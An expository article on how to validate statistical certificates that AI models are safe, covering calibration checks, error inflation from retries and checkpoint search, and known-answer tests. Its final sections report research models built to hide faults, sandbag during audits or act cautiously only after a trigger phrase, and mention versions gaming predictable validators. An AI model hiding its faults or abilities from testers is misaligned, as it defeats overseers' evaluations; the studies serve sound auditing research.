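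The histogram is flat because opposite errors cancel out. When the simulated model happens to fail often, its true failure rate tends to rank high among draws from the prior, and when it seldom fails, the rate tends to rank low. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) concludes that a method returning the prior would pass any joint calibration test. But Modrák and colleagues show that this limitation applies only to test quantities that don't depend on the data.

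Their remedy is to rank the likelihood, the probability of the simulated results at a given failure rate. For y failures in n trials it is proportional to

p^y × (1 − p)^(n − y).

The tester calculates the likelihood of the results at the true rate and at each of the software's draws. The true rate produced the results, so it tends to fit them better than a random draw from the prior. Its likelihood therefore ranks too high whether the model failed often or rarely, so the errors no longer cancel.

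Modrák and colleagues tried this on a model with two unknown averages and three observations. When the software returned the prior, the ranks of the averages looked fine, but checking the likelihood revealed the problem after a few simulations. When the software ignored only the first observation, detection took about 20 simulations. With 20 observations and one of them ignored, the discrepancy in the overall likelihood was still small after 1,000 simulations. Checking the likelihood of the ignored observation alone revealed the mistake much sooner, but a tester would have to suspect that observation or check all of them.

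They also prove that any error in the posterior can be detected with some data-dependent quantity. Their proof uses the ratio of the correct posterior to the computed one, which a tester can't calculate without knowing the correct posterior. In practice, they recommend the likelihood as a default.

### Other errors that the ranks can miss

Checking each unknown separately can hide errors in how they relate. In another experiment by Modrák and colleagues, the software treated two correlated averages as independent. The ranks for each average were uniform, but checking the likelihood and the averages' sum, difference and product revealed the mistake. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a study of how language models make decisions, used 999 simulations and claims only that each parameter's posterior is calibrated separately.

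An error can also be confined to a small part of the prior. In *Posterior SBC*, Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) studied a model with 50 groups of five observations each, much like 50 prompt templates with five prompts each. They programmed it in two mathematically equivalent ways. After 500 simulations from the prior, neither version showed a noticeable problem.

They then repeated the check around a particular data set, using the posterior from the observed data as the new prior. The procedure draws a true value from that posterior, simulates further data, and ranks the true value within a posterior based on both the observed and simulated data. One version failed on a data set whose groups differed a lot. Its posteriors gave too little probability to high values of the overall average, which would make false passes more likely if that average were a failure rate. The other version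 failed on a data set with similar groups. The sampling software printed warnings in these cases, but they did not show the direction or size of the error.

Even a correct posterior can lead to a wrong certificate if the tester calculates the wrong number from it. Sennhenn-Reulen (2025), in *Prior-Posterior Derived-Predictive Consistency Checks*, gives an example from forestry, where the growth of a tree in a typical stand differs from average growth across stands. Failure rates across prompt templates can differ in the same way. Suppose the log odds of failure vary between templates with a standard deviation of 1, and a typical template has a failure rate of 0.8%. The average over all templates is about 1.3%, because templates with high failure rates raise the average more than those with low rates reduce it. A tester who uses the typical template's rate as the overall rate could wrongly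 certify this model under a 1% limit.

Ranking the miscalculated quantity doesn't reveal the error if the tester applies the same wrong formula to the true values and the posterior draws, because the ranks remain uniform. Sennhenn-Reulen's check instead compares the calculated quantity with outcomes simulated for a clearly defined population.

### A classifier in place of ranks

Test quantities chosen by hand may miss an error. Yao and Domke (2023), in *Discriminative Calibration*, train a classifier to distinguish true values from the software's draws. For each simulated data set, the classifier sees the data and one candidate value at a time, and estimates whether that value is the true one. If the software's posterior is correct, the true value is another draw from it, so no classifier can do better than chance on new simulations. Because the classifier sees the data, it can also detect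 software that returns the prior instead of the posterior.

To test whether the classifier's success is more than luck, Yao and Domke keep it fixed after training and randomly swap the labels "true" and "computed" within each data set held back from training. They repeat this many times and count how often the classifier scores at least as well with swapped labels as with the real ones. This test has the right false-positive rate for any number of simulations and any classifier, although a poor classifier will miss more errors.

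In experiments with deliberately distorted posteriors, the classifier detected errors more often than rank tests corrected for multiple comparisons. Sometimes it did as well as rank tests that used ten times as many simulations. The classifier also estimates how far the computed posterior is from the correct one, which is useful because almost any approximation will fail a test of exactness given enough simulations, even when the error is too small to matter.

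The classifier's score is still an average over simulated data sets, so it can look good even if the posterior is badly wrong for the results of a particular real test.

### Uniform ranks with a high false-pass rate

Software can pass all these checks and still certify an unsafe model far more than 5% of the time. In the example with a 1% limit and a Beta(1, 99) prior, the posterior comes from an exact formula, so the ranks are uniform. The software certifies a model after 200 trials without a failure, and a model that fails exactly 1% of the time has a 0.99^200, or 13.4%, chance of being certified.

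This is because the prior has the same effect as 99 additional trials without a failure. The Bayesian rule gives the same verdict as a Clopper–Pearson test that adds those 99 imaginary trials to the real ones. A more optimistic prior adds more imaginary trials, as the next table shows for a 1% limit and a 95% threshold.

| Prior | Probability of safety before testing | Failure-free trials needed | Boundary model passes | Unsafe share of certified models, if the prior is right |
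|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | 1% | 298 | 5.0% | 4.95% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 63% | 200 | 13.4% | 4.95% |
| Beta(1, 199) | 86.5% | 100 | 36.6% | 4.95% |
| Beta(1, 299) | 95.05% | 0 | 100% | 4.95% |

All four certificates have uniform ranks. The last one requires no testing at all.

Engineers who test automated vehicles face the same choice of prior. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) notes that Jeffreys' prior requires less test driving than a flat prior (which matches the usual hypothesis test), but objects that Jeffreys' prior favours accident rates near zero. If a test allows no accidents and requires a 95% probability of safety, Jeffreys' prior cuts the required driving by 36%, but a vehicle whose accident rate is exactly at the limit then passes about 15% of the time.

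### What a Bayesian certificate guarantees

The certificate does guarantee that every model that passes has at most a 5% posterior probability of being unsafe, as the last column of the table shows. If the prior correctly describes the models that developers submit, at most 5% of certified models are unsafe on average.

This differs from a false-pass rate of 5%, which is how often the test passes an unsafe model. The FDA draft makes the same distinction for drug trials. The Bayesian probability of a false positive is conditional on a positive conclusion, while the traditional one is conditional on the treatment having no effect. Averaging the false-pass rate over the prior doesn't give the share of certified models that are unsafe. With the Beta(1, 199) prior, a randomly drawn unsafe model passes 24% of the time, and few certified models are unsafe only because few submitted models are.

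A Bayesian would reply that the public cares about the share of unsafe models among those certified, and that protecting against the worst case wastes effort on models that are rare. If the Beta(1, 99) prior is right, the 200-trial test passes 50% of safe models. A test that requires 299 trials without a failure, which keeps the false-pass rate below 5%, passes only 39% of them. The extra trials reduce the unsafe share of certified models from 4.95% to 1.8%, which is lower than the tester asked for. There is a similar argument in the FDA draft about priors that draw on earlier trials. According to the draft, it is philosophically inconsistent to judge such a prior by what happens when a drug has no effect if the prior assumes that the drug has one.

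The reply depends on the prior being right, and simulation-based calibration can't test that, because it draws the true rates from the same prior. Suppose the tester uses Beta(1, 99), but the submitted models really follow Beta(1, 49), with an average failure rate of 2%. The unsafe share of certified models is then 8.2%. If 90% of the submitted models are boundary cases and the rest fail 0.1% of the time, the unsafe share is 60%. Developers could produce a similar mix by releasing each model as soon as they think it might pass.

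For this reason, the FDA draft distinguishes the *analysis prior*, which the software uses, from the *design prior*, which generates the true values in a simulation. It recommends trying several plausible design priors, including pessimistic ones. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) builds the uncertainty into the analysis by using a set of priors and reporting the widest resulting interval. A certificate could likewise require a 95% probability of safety under every prior in a set. If the set runs from Beta(1, 1), the uniform prior, to Beta(1, 99), the uniform prior is the strictest, and a model again needs 298 trials without a failure.

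The FDA draft also allows designers to set the threshold so that the traditional error rate stays within its target, particularly when the prior contains little outside information. They can calculate the threshold algebraically for simple tests and by simulation for complicated ones. For the 200-trial certificate, no threshold that lets some models pass can bring the false-pass rate down to 5%, because a boundary model meets even the strictest requirement, a perfect record, 13.4% of the time. With 299 trials, the 95% threshold is strict enough, because even one failure lowers the probability of safety to 91%. The false-pass rate is then 4.95%, whatever the true distribution of submitted models.

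## Testing the whole procedure, with search, retries and new versions

The checks so far apply to one calculation, run once on one model. In practice, a developer may train several versions and submit the most promising one, a tester may repeat a failed run, and either may adjust the judge along the way. The whole procedure can therefore pass unsafe models much more than 5% of the time, even if 5% is the correct error rate for a single calculation.

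### How a valid test ends up in an invalid procedure

Suppose a boundary model has a probability a of passing one attempt. It fails that attempt with probability 1 − a. If the attempts are independent, it fails all G of them with probability (1 − a)^G, so the chance that it passes at least once is

1 − (1 − a)^G.

If each of ten independent attempts has a chance a = 5% of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40.1%. If the attempts aren't independent, that chance can be anywhere from 5%, when they all succeed or fail together, to 50%, when no two ever succeed together.

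The formula also applies to a developer who tests ten unsafe checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training) and releases one that passes. If each checkpoint has a 5% chance of passing, the developer has a 40% chance of getting an unsafe model certified. A certificate that gives the error rate as 5% would therefore mislead people who use the released model, even though that rate is correct for each checkpoint.

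The next table shows how some common habits affect the test with a 1% limit, which requires 299 prompts without a failure. It assumes that prompts, checkpoints and judge mistakes are independent, and that the judge never flags a good answer.

| Procedure | Chance of a false pass |
|---|---|
| One run of 299 prompts, scored without mistakes | 5.0% |
| The tester updates the upper bound after every prompt and stops once it is below 1%, or after 913 prompts | 11.8% |
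| One run, scored by a judge that misses 10% of failures | 6.7% |
| One run, scored by five such judges, of which the tester keeps the most lenient | 12.3% |
| Ten boundary checkpoints, each with its own run | 39.8% |

The tester who keeps updating the bound gets five chances to pass the model, because the exact bound first falls below 1% at 299 prompts with no failures, 473 with one, 628 with two, 773 with three and 913 with four. The five judges could be five versions of one judge's instructions, each tried on the test answers. One judge misses a single failure 10% of the time, but at least one of the five misses it 41% of the time.

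Repeated attempts inflate the error rate less when their results mostly agree. Sun and colleagues combined two tests of whether a generic drug is equivalent to the original, each with an error rate near 5%. Using the second test whenever the first failed to show equivalence raised the error rate to 5.87%. They also prove that the combined error rate of K valid tests is at most K times the nominal level, and that some sets of tests reach this limit.

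A second try is acceptable if the claimed error rate accounts for it. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that decides whether a hospital may accept some of an AI system's diagnoses without review. The procedure first tries to certify single runs of the system. If that fails, it tries to certify the consensus of five runs, and if that also fails, it sends every case to a clinician. Each certification uses a one-sided 95% bound, which allows a 5% chance of error, so the claimed error rate for the two together should be about 10%, unless a simulation of the whole sequence supports a lower figure.

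### Searching and testing on the same data

When the best candidate is chosen and tested on the same data, every candidate has a chance to pass. Mahato and Dhungana (2026) measured this effect in *ProxyGuard* for researchers who replace a confidential data set with a substitute, such as synthetic data. Their null hypothesis is that the substitute is inadequate, so wrongly validating it corresponds to a false pass in a safety test.

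Each of 5,000 simulations generated 20 inadequate substitutes and selected the one with the strongest evidence. The selected substitute passed 43.46% of the time when tested on the same data, but only 3.08% of the time when tested on data that had stayed sealed until the choice was final. The first figure is close to the 45.6% that the formula predicts for at least one pass in 20 independent attempts at 3% each.

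They also tried keeping the original data and correcting for all 20 candidates with Holm's method. At a nominal level of 5%, the strongest candidate must then pass at 5%/20, or 0.25%, the next at 5%/19, and so on. This reduced false validations to 2.36%.

A developer choosing among 20 checkpoints has the same two options. With a 1% limit, Holm's method requires the best checkpoint to complete 597 prompts without a failure, so testing all 20 takes 11,940 model answers. The developer can instead use 299 prompts for the search and a sealed set of 299 for the final test. This takes almost the same number of prompts but only 6,279 model answers, because only one checkpoint is run on the sealed set.

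### Repeated certification and the error budget

New data for every attempt prevents overfitting, but the false passes still add up. Mahato and Dhungana simulated a sequence of candidates, each tested on 250 new records. They compared a fixed nominal level of 5% with a shrinking one, in which attempt t is tested at

5% × 6/(π²t²).

Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, these levels add up to 5% however many attempts there are.

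| Attempts so far | At least one false validation, fixed level | At least one false validation, shrinking level | Chance that a good candidate passes at this attempt, shrinking level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4% | 2.0% | 100% |
| 10 | 27.1% | 3.0% | 91.4% |
| 25 | 54.9% | 3.1% | 81.3% |
| 50 | 79.8% | 3.2% | 65.1% |

deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, compares three such schedules for an AI system that leaves the market and seeks certification again 24 times. Each certification uses 400 new trials and a 5% limit. In the simulation, the system fails 2% of the time at 70% of its certifications and exactly 5% of the time at the rest. The total error allowance is 5%, and the schedules work as follows:

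- **Fixed reset** tests at a nominal level of 5% every time.
- **Halving** tests at 2.5%, then 1.25%, and so on.
- **Alpha-investing** treats the allowance as money. Every test costs something, and every certificate earns some back.

| Schedule | At least one false pass in 24 certifications | Acceptable systems that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reset | 23.1% | 93.8% |
| Alpha-investing | 33.8% | 92.1% |
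| Halving | 1.0% | 21.1% |

The first row can be checked by hand. At a nominal 5%, the exact test allows up to 12 failures in 400 trials and passes a boundary system 3.55% of the time. Each certification therefore has a 1.07% chance (30% × 3.55%) of being a false pass. Over 24 certifications, the formula gives a 22.7% chance of at least one false pass.

Alpha-investing has the highest figure because it controls a different quantity, roughly the share of certificates that are false. That share was 2.7% in the simulation, and deVadoss suggests that it may be what a regulator cares about. Fixed reset did better even on this measure, at 1.6%, but it offers no guarantee. If all 24 systems were boundary cases, fixed reset would issue an average of 0.85 false certificates, and alpha-investing an average of at most 0.05.

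Halving rejects most acceptable systems partly because the number of trials stays at 400 while the standard for passing rises steeply. With a 1% limit, halving requires 988 prompts without a failure at the tenth attempt and 1,954 at the 24th. Mahato and Dhungana's schedule requires 806 and 981 at the same attempts. Even 981 is hard for a good model, since one that fails on 0.1% of prompts would complete that many without a failure only 37% of the time. A tester at that stage would want more prompts and a rule that allows a few failures.

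The simulation's results also depend heavily on the choice of unsafe cases. The original plan gave the unacceptable systems an 8% failure rate, and at that rate no schedule produced a false pass in more than 0.08% of sequences. deVadoss therefore added the boundary case after the first run.

### A test that keeps changing

The test can change as well as the model. A tester may replace the judge, edit its instructions or revise the pass mark, and any of these can make the test more lenient. Sun and colleagues cite an AI agent that tests hypotheses with a target error rate of 10%. Replacing its language model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, with Claude Haiku 3.5 raised its estimated error rate on one benchmark from 8.2% to 78.0%.

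Their own work is about AI data analysts, not safety tests. One of their two analysts is the drug-equivalence agent described earlier, and the other decides whether a company should launch a new product feature. Both keep receiving updates, and the aim is that no update ever pushes the rate of wrong approvals above 5%. Their method, continual validation, treats every update as follows:

1. Freeze the new version, including its language model, instructions, tools, code and thresholds.
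2. Fix the null scenarios, the number of simulated data sets and this attempt's share of the error budget. If the new version uses a kind of information that the existing scenarios don't vary, add scenarios that do.
3. Simulate new data in every scenario, and run the new version on them alongside a fixed reference test whose error rate is known to be low.
4. Calculate an exact upper bound on the new version's error rate in each scenario.
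5. Put the new version into use only if every bound is at or below 4.52%. Otherwise keep the old one.

The procedure allows at most a 0.5% chance of ever approving a version whose error rate exceeds 4.52% in one of its scenarios. Of this, 0.1 percentage points cover uncertainty about the reference test, and the updates share the rest on the same shrinking schedule as above. A rejected update also uses up its share, because otherwise a developer could resubmit at the same level until one passed. The 4.52% limit comes from the overall target of 5%, since even if an invalid version approved everything, the error rate of any decision would be at most 99.5% × 4.52% + 0.5%, or just under 5%.

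Running the reference test on the same data as the new version reduces the number of simulated data sets needed, because the simulation then only has to show that the new version adds few wrong approvals to those of the reference test. The number is smallest when the new version adds none. If the reference test's error rate is 4%, such a version needs 1,414 simulated data sets per scenario at the first update, compared with 28,008 without the comparison. At the thousandth update, it needs 4,050.

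New data are necessary because a version can pass a stored benchmark without being valid. Sun and colleagues describe an extreme example, a version that copies the reference test's result on every stored data set and approves everything else. An invalid version can also pass on new data if the scenarios are predictable, for instance by being valid only at the sample sizes the validator is known to use. Drawing some scenarios at random after the freeze prevents this. In one experiment, the random scenarios exposed twelve updates whose error rates were too high at sample sizes outside the original set.

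Sun and colleagues compared continual validation with four other policies. Claude Sonnet 5.5 acted as the developer and proposed one update in each of ten rounds, and each policy had 20 runs per analyst. The policies were:

- **No validation** accepts every update that runs.
- **The improvement test** accepts an update if it clearly raises the chance of approving good drugs or features.
- **The static benchmark** checks every update on the same stored simulations.
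- **Learn then Test**, a method from Angelopoulos and colleagues, checks a fixed list of settings once, before the first update, and accepts only those. Here it tested them in order, starting with the lowest estimated error rate, and stopped at the first failure. To approve any invalid setting, it would have to pass the first invalid one on the list, so the list's length doesn't raise the risk.

| Policy | Runs with a version above 5%, drug analyst | Runs with a version above 5%, product analyst |
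|---|---|---|
| No validation | 20 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Improvement test | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Static benchmark | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Learn then Test | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Continual validation | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The improvement test passed a product analyst that approved 81.7% of useless features. A rule that approves almost every feature also approves almost all the good ones, so a policy that checks only for improvement favours it. Safety testers face similar pressure to approve too much whenever developers complain about false alarms.

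Learn then Test was safe, but it could not accept decision rules that the developer invented along the way. Its final versions achieved 52% of an idealised policy's power (the chance of a correct approval) for the drug analyst and 80% for the product analyst. Continual validation achieved 82% and 96%. In one run, it rejected a proposal that checked the product data every day and had an error rate of 17%. Claude then wrote a rule that allowed early launches only on very strong evidence, and the final version's error rate was 4.3%.

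The static benchmark's mixed results depended on which scenarios it included. All six harmful updates to the product analyst had high error rates in scenarios the benchmark included, but the harmful updates to the drug analyst had high error rates in scenarios it lacked. Continual validation could add scenarios, which explains part of its advantage.

Twenty runs without a bad version are weak evidence by themselves, because the exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 13.9%. The 0.5% claim depends on the proof, which covers only the simulated scenarios. For the drug analyst, the versions in use exceeded 5% in at most 24 of 690 other scenarios, reaching 5.8% when volunteers with extreme results were more likely to drop out.

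The freeze, the new data, the shrinking budget and the counting of failed attempts all carry over to a safety test. So does Sun and colleagues' rule that a new version may judge only data that arrive after its approval. Without that rule, someone could respond to a model's failure by proposing a version of the test that passes exactly those results and otherwise copies the old version. In simulations the two would have practically the same error rate, so the new version would be approved and could pass the model on the same results.

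The simulations are harder to carry over to AI safety tests. The drug analyst applied a fixed rule to numbers, and the researchers could create realistic null data by resampling data from real volunteers. Simulating a safety test with an AI judge requires realistic answers from unsafe models, and the proof assumes that the procedure can't distinguish simulated data from real data.

### Checking a software package from end to end

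Many testers let software choose the statistical method, and that choice is part of the procedure too. Arawjo first checked each method in his package separately. He then ran simulated evaluation results through the package's main function, which picks a method based on the type and amount of data. The simulated data had 15 to 1,000 items and two to ten models or prompts, with and without an AI judge. Across 717,600 calls, nominal 95% intervals for a single model contained the true value 95.4% of the time, and tests with a nominal level of 5% had an average error rate of 3.7%.

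Given these precise averages, a large mistake in how the parts fit together is unlikely. But the results give little information about any particular setting, because each had only 100 repetitions, which means a standard error of 2.2 percentage points at an error rate of 5%. If 1,000 settings all had a true rate of 5%, the highest estimate would be about 13%, so a real problem of that size would be hard to distinguish from noise. An average of 3.7% could also come from a rate of 3% in 95% of the settings and 17% in the other 5%.

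A hundred repetitions can show that a setting's error rate is below 5% only if they contain at most one error. A setting with a true rate of 3.7% would produce so few errors 11% of the time. To validate the package for certification, a tester would pick the few settings that match the planned test, put the model at the limit, and run each setting many thousands of times.

The run also didn't use the package's default adjustment for multiple comparisons in tests that correct for an AI judge. Arawjo chose the adjustment by hand because the default would have replaced the p-values he wanted to check. Users who rely on the default are therefore using a combination of test and adjustment that this run didn't cover.

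### Freezing and simulating the procedure

The practical rule is to freeze everything that can change the verdict and then simulate all of it. That includes:

- how many checkpoints the developer may test, and how the developer chooses among them;
- the number of retries, and whether each uses new prompts;
- the rule for stopping;
- the judge, its instructions and the exact version of its language model, since a provider can update a model without changing its name;
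- the treatment of missing or broken answers;
- the statistical method, the software version and the pass mark.

Each simulated run then starts with the developer's unsafe checkpoints and ends with the final decision. The run counts as a false pass if any of those checkpoints gets a certificate. Suppose a developer has three boundary checkpoints and may retry each one once on new prompts. The tester stops as soon as the upper bound falls below 1%, or after 913 prompts. Each attempt has an 11.8% chance of getting a certificate, so six independent attempts give a 53% chance of a false pass.

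Bringing this down to 5% requires a false-pass rate of at most 0.85% per attempt. Requiring a fixed run of 475 prompts without a failure achieves that. A model that fails on 0.1% of prompts then passes a single attempt 62% of the time, compared with 74% for a 299-prompt test.

Human judgement is harder to simulate, because a tester may want to decide case by case whether to exclude an ambiguous prompt or which of two judges to believe. Sun and colleagues solve this problem for an AI analyst that chooses among a fixed set of analyses, and their method works equally well for people. The simulation counts a pass whenever any of the permitted choices would lead to one. If the list of choices is complete, the resulting false-pass rate is an upper limit on the real rate, whatever the tester chooses. A right to refuse a certificate doesn't need to be simulated, because extra refusals can't create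 false passes.

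## Trying the test on cases whose answer is known

A simulation generates its data from rules its designer wrote. If those rules leave out something that happens in real tests, a faulty procedure can look valid in every run. Testers can reduce this risk by trying the procedure on real cases where they already know the answer.

Real data alone aren't enough to measure a test's error rate. *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (van Rooyen, 2026) examined a procedure that decides whether brain responses to a sound vary smoothly or fall into two distinct states. One version never reported two states on data simulated to vary smoothly, but it did on 12 of 100 data sets redrawn from real brain recordings. Nobody can say whether those 12 verdicts are errors, because the true pattern in the recordings is unknown.

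Testers commonly get real data with a known answer in three ways. An *A/A test* compares a thing with itself, so any difference it reports is an error. A *negative control* is a situation in which the effect under study can't exist. A tester can also build a model that is certain to be unsafe and see whether it passes. A/A tests and ordinary negative controls measure how often a method finds an effect that isn't there, but measuring false passes requires unsafe models.

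### Comparing a model with itself

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran A/A tests on AI models that companies offer online, sending each service the same prompts more than once and comparing the scores. On one benchmark, the median service's scores differed between runs on 2.8% of items. On another, whose automatic judge is sensitive to small changes in wording, the figure was 25%. An auditor who took a 10% difference as proof that a company had swapped its model would wrongly accuse at least half of the unchanged services on the second benchmark.

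The comparison is valid only if the model is unchanged. One service's scores differed from those it gave two months earlier on 33.6% of items. Ordinary variation would explain differences on about 2.0%, so the model behind the name had apparently changed.

Suppose a test is meant to certify that a new version of a model fails less than two percentage points more often than the old one. If the tester compares the old version with itself, the true difference is zero, so every refusal to certify is a false alarm. The tester can also create a boundary case by planting failures in one of the two sets of answers. If the model fails 5% of the time, the tester marks each acceptable answer in that set as a failure with probability 0.02/0.95, or about 2.1%. The true difference is then exactly two points, so every pass is a false pass. If real failures come in clusters, the tester should plant failures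 in clusters too.

### Brain scans without a task

The best-known check of this kind comes from brain research using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Software divides the brain into small cubes, called voxels, and tests which ones respond to a task. It is designed to have at most a 5% chance of reporting even one false response anywhere in the brain.

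Many studies look for clusters of neighbouring voxels. The software keeps every voxel with a p-value below a threshold, often 0.01 or 0.001, and then reports any cluster that is too large to be noise. The size limit comes from a theory of how large noise clusters get.

Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015), in *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, tested the three most common software packages on scans of 396 healthy people at rest, which they analysed as if the people had been doing a task. Some analyses compared two random groups from the same pool, which is an A/A test. Others looked for a response in a single group, which is a negative control because an imaginary task can't cause a response. They ran 1,000 random analyses for each combination of settings, 1.92 million in total, and counted an error whenever the software reported a difference or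 a response.

Error rates stayed within 5% for tests of single voxels but reached 60% for cluster tests with the 0.01 threshold. A popular rule of thumb, which accepts any cluster of at least 80 cubic millimetres at a threshold of 0.001, produced a false finding in 50% to 90% of analyses with four of the five tools. The researchers also tried a permutation test, which sets the size limit by randomly reshuffling the real data. Its error rate stayed near 5%, except in some single-group analyses. The published version of the study, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson's *Cluster failure* (2016), extended the check to 3 million analyses and reached the same conclusions.

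The main cause was that the packages wrongly assumed the correlation in noise between two points in the brain falls with distance along a bell-shaped curve. In real scans the curve has a much longer tail, so large clusters of pure noise are more common. A simulation that used the bell-shaped curve could not have revealed this. One package, AFNI, set its size limit by simulating such noise, so further data from the same simulator would have made the limit look correct.

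### The dispute over the brain scans

In *FMRI Clustering in AFNI*, Cox, Chen and colleagues (2017) defended their package, objecting that the 2016 paper's headline error rate of "up to 70%" was the worst of more than 3,000 results. Most of the standard methods had error rates of 15% to 40% at the 0.01 threshold and 5% to 15% at 0.001. The 2016 paper had also exposed a bug in AFNI's simulator, but they found that it added at most about five percentage points to the error rate. The typical range is a fairer summary of past research than the maximum, but a claim that the error rate never exceeds 5% must hold even in the worst case, and here even the typical results contradict it.

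In *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, Flandin and Friston (2017) made two other objections. The theory behind the size limit holds only for strict thresholds, so they considered the failure at 0.01 well known. They also argued that the single-group analyses weren't true negative controls. Everyone had the same imaginary task timing, so any disturbance at the same moment in every scan could look like a response. Comparing two groups cancels out such a disturbance. When they repeated a two-group analysis at the 0.001 threshold, the error rates were acceptable.

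Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017) pointed out in a commentary on *Cluster failure* that Flandin and Friston's repeat also converted the scans to 3-millimetre voxels instead of the 2 millimetres in the original study. When Mueller's team converted 47 scans of their own to smaller voxels, the p-values fell every time, on average by more than half. An error rate measured at one setting may therefore be wrong for another.

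Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018), in *Cluster failure revisited*, responded with new imaginary tasks, including one with random timing for each person, but error rates didn't fall. The critics were partly right about the single-group analyses, however. The permutation test's remaining errors came from artefacts in the scans, such as the signal from a large vein. After the researchers removed the artefacts and used two-sided tests, the permutation test's error rate was close to 5% at all three scanning sites, though at one site they first had to retrain the cleaning software on local scans. The same cleaning did not bring the standard method they tried down to 5%.

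The follow-up also found that a stricter nominal level does not adequately fix a faulty test. Lowering the level from 5% to 1% should cut the number of errors by 80%, but in 18,000 analyses with standard methods it cut them by only 31%. With a 31% reduction, a test with an actual error rate of 15% at a nominal 5% would still have an actual error rate of about 10% at a nominal 1%.

The 2016 paper originally said that its results called about 40,000 studies into question. Nichols expressed regret for that number in *Errata for Cluster failure* (NISOx blog, 2016) and estimated that about 3,500 papers had used a threshold of 0.01 or looser. The 2018 paper put the number at about 2,500 out of 23,000. Many of these papers' findings may still be correct, because a strong effect would remain significant under a valid test.

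### Negative controls in drug-safety research

Drug-safety researchers use negative controls both to check a method and to correct it. They often rely on health records, where people who take a drug differ in many ways from people who don't, so a harmless drug can appear dangerous. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* gives the example of comparing two blood thinners, dabigatran and warfarin, using ingrown nails as the negative control, since neither drug is thought to cause them. If the method finds a difference in ingrown nails between the two drugs, the cause must be bias or chance.

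With enough controls, researchers can estimate how large the bias usually is. *Risk of aortic aneurysm and dissection following exposure to fluoroquinolones* examined whether a group of antibiotics damages the body's main artery. The researchers ran the same analysis on 38 substances with no known causal link to such damage, including vitamin C, and used the spread of the results to adjust their p-values. *A curated and standardized adverse drug event resource* credits this method, called *empirical calibration*, to Schuemie and colleagues.

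A simple version works with the logarithm of the relative risk, which is zero for a harmless drug. It assumes that the bias is normally distributed and estimates its mean μ and standard deviation τ from the controls. For a drug with estimate b and standard error s, the ordinary test calculates z = b/s, while the calibrated one calculates

z = (b − μ) / √(s² + τ²).

Suppose μ is 0.10, τ is 0.15 and s is 0.10. A drug with a relative risk of 1.35 has b = 0.30, so calibration lowers z from 3.0 to 1.1 and raises the p-value from 0.003 to 0.27. With this much bias, the ordinary test would flag 35% of harmless drugs instead of 5%. In a larger study with s = 0.02, it would flag 83%, because more data reduces the random error but not the bias.

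The correction works only if the controls have the same kinds of bias as the drug of interest. Also, 38 controls are too few to confirm an error rate of 5% directly. Even if none of them gave a false signal, the upper 95% confidence bound on the error rate would be 7.6%.

A control must also match exactly what the test is meant to detect. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, simulated a system with an alarm that goes off when new data no longer resemble a reference sample. They fed it fault-free data at three levels of demand, and the alarm went off in 15 of 15, 0 of 15 and 14 of 15 cases. The reference sample came from the middle level, so the alarms at the other two levels correctly signalled a difference. Counting them as false because the data had no faults would give a misleading false-alarm rate of 64%.

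### Models built to be unsafe

Researchers can check how often a safety test wrongly certifies a model by trying it on models known to be unsafe. They usually have to build these models by training or instructing a model to misbehave.

For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models with hidden faults, such as a secret political loyalty or a habit of inventing citations. They built each of 14 faults into models in four ways and trained the models not to admit them. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its fault. Averaged over the tools it used, the agent found the fault in 51.3% of investigations when models were built in the way that was easiest to detect, and in 22.2% when they were built in the hardest. With the best tool, it found the fault in 58.0% of investigations across all the models. If a certificate required only that the agent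 find nothing, the false-pass rate would be 42% even with that tool. A real audit might do worse, because this agent knew that every model had a planted fault.

An audit by the UK AI Security Institute also included harmless models. In Taylor, Black and colleagues' *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team built five models, two of which hid their abilities during tests, and another team had to identify them. At first, the second team classified only one of the five correctly. It missed one of the two deceptive models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. After it was allowed more methods, it classified two correctly. One miss in two is compatible with almost any miss rate, since the exact 90% interval runs from 2.5% to 97.5%. Taylor and colleagues say that their ten models, including five from a practice round, are too few for any statistical guarantee.

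Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested a check for models that behave more cautiously during a safety test than they normally would. The check looks for improbable patterns of answers, such as failing easy items while passing hard ones. They set the check to flag 10% of 171 ordinary models, then gave models secret instructions to be cautious, in three wordings. The table shows how many runs the check flagged.

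| When the model was extra cautious | Plain wording | Persona | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in its weakest category of harm | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Only after a trigger phrase | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| On every item | 2 of 11 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Even with 10 of 11 runs flagged, the upper 95% bound on the miss rate is 36%. Combining the three wordings gives 3 misses in 31 runs and an upper bound of 23%, provided the runs are independent, which is doubtful if the same models were used for all three. The bottom row shows a more serious problem. With the plain wording, the check missed 9 of 11 models that were cautious on every item, so its miss rate for such models is at least 53% with 95% confidence. A tester who had built only the first kind of model would not have found this problem.

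### The number of unsafe cases needed

The zero-failure calculation applies here too, with unsafe models in place of prompts and passes in place of failures. If the test's false-pass rate f is 5%, the chance that none of N independent unsafe cases passes is 0.95^N. For 95% confidence that f is below 5%, this chance must be at most 5%, which requires

N ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) = 58.4.

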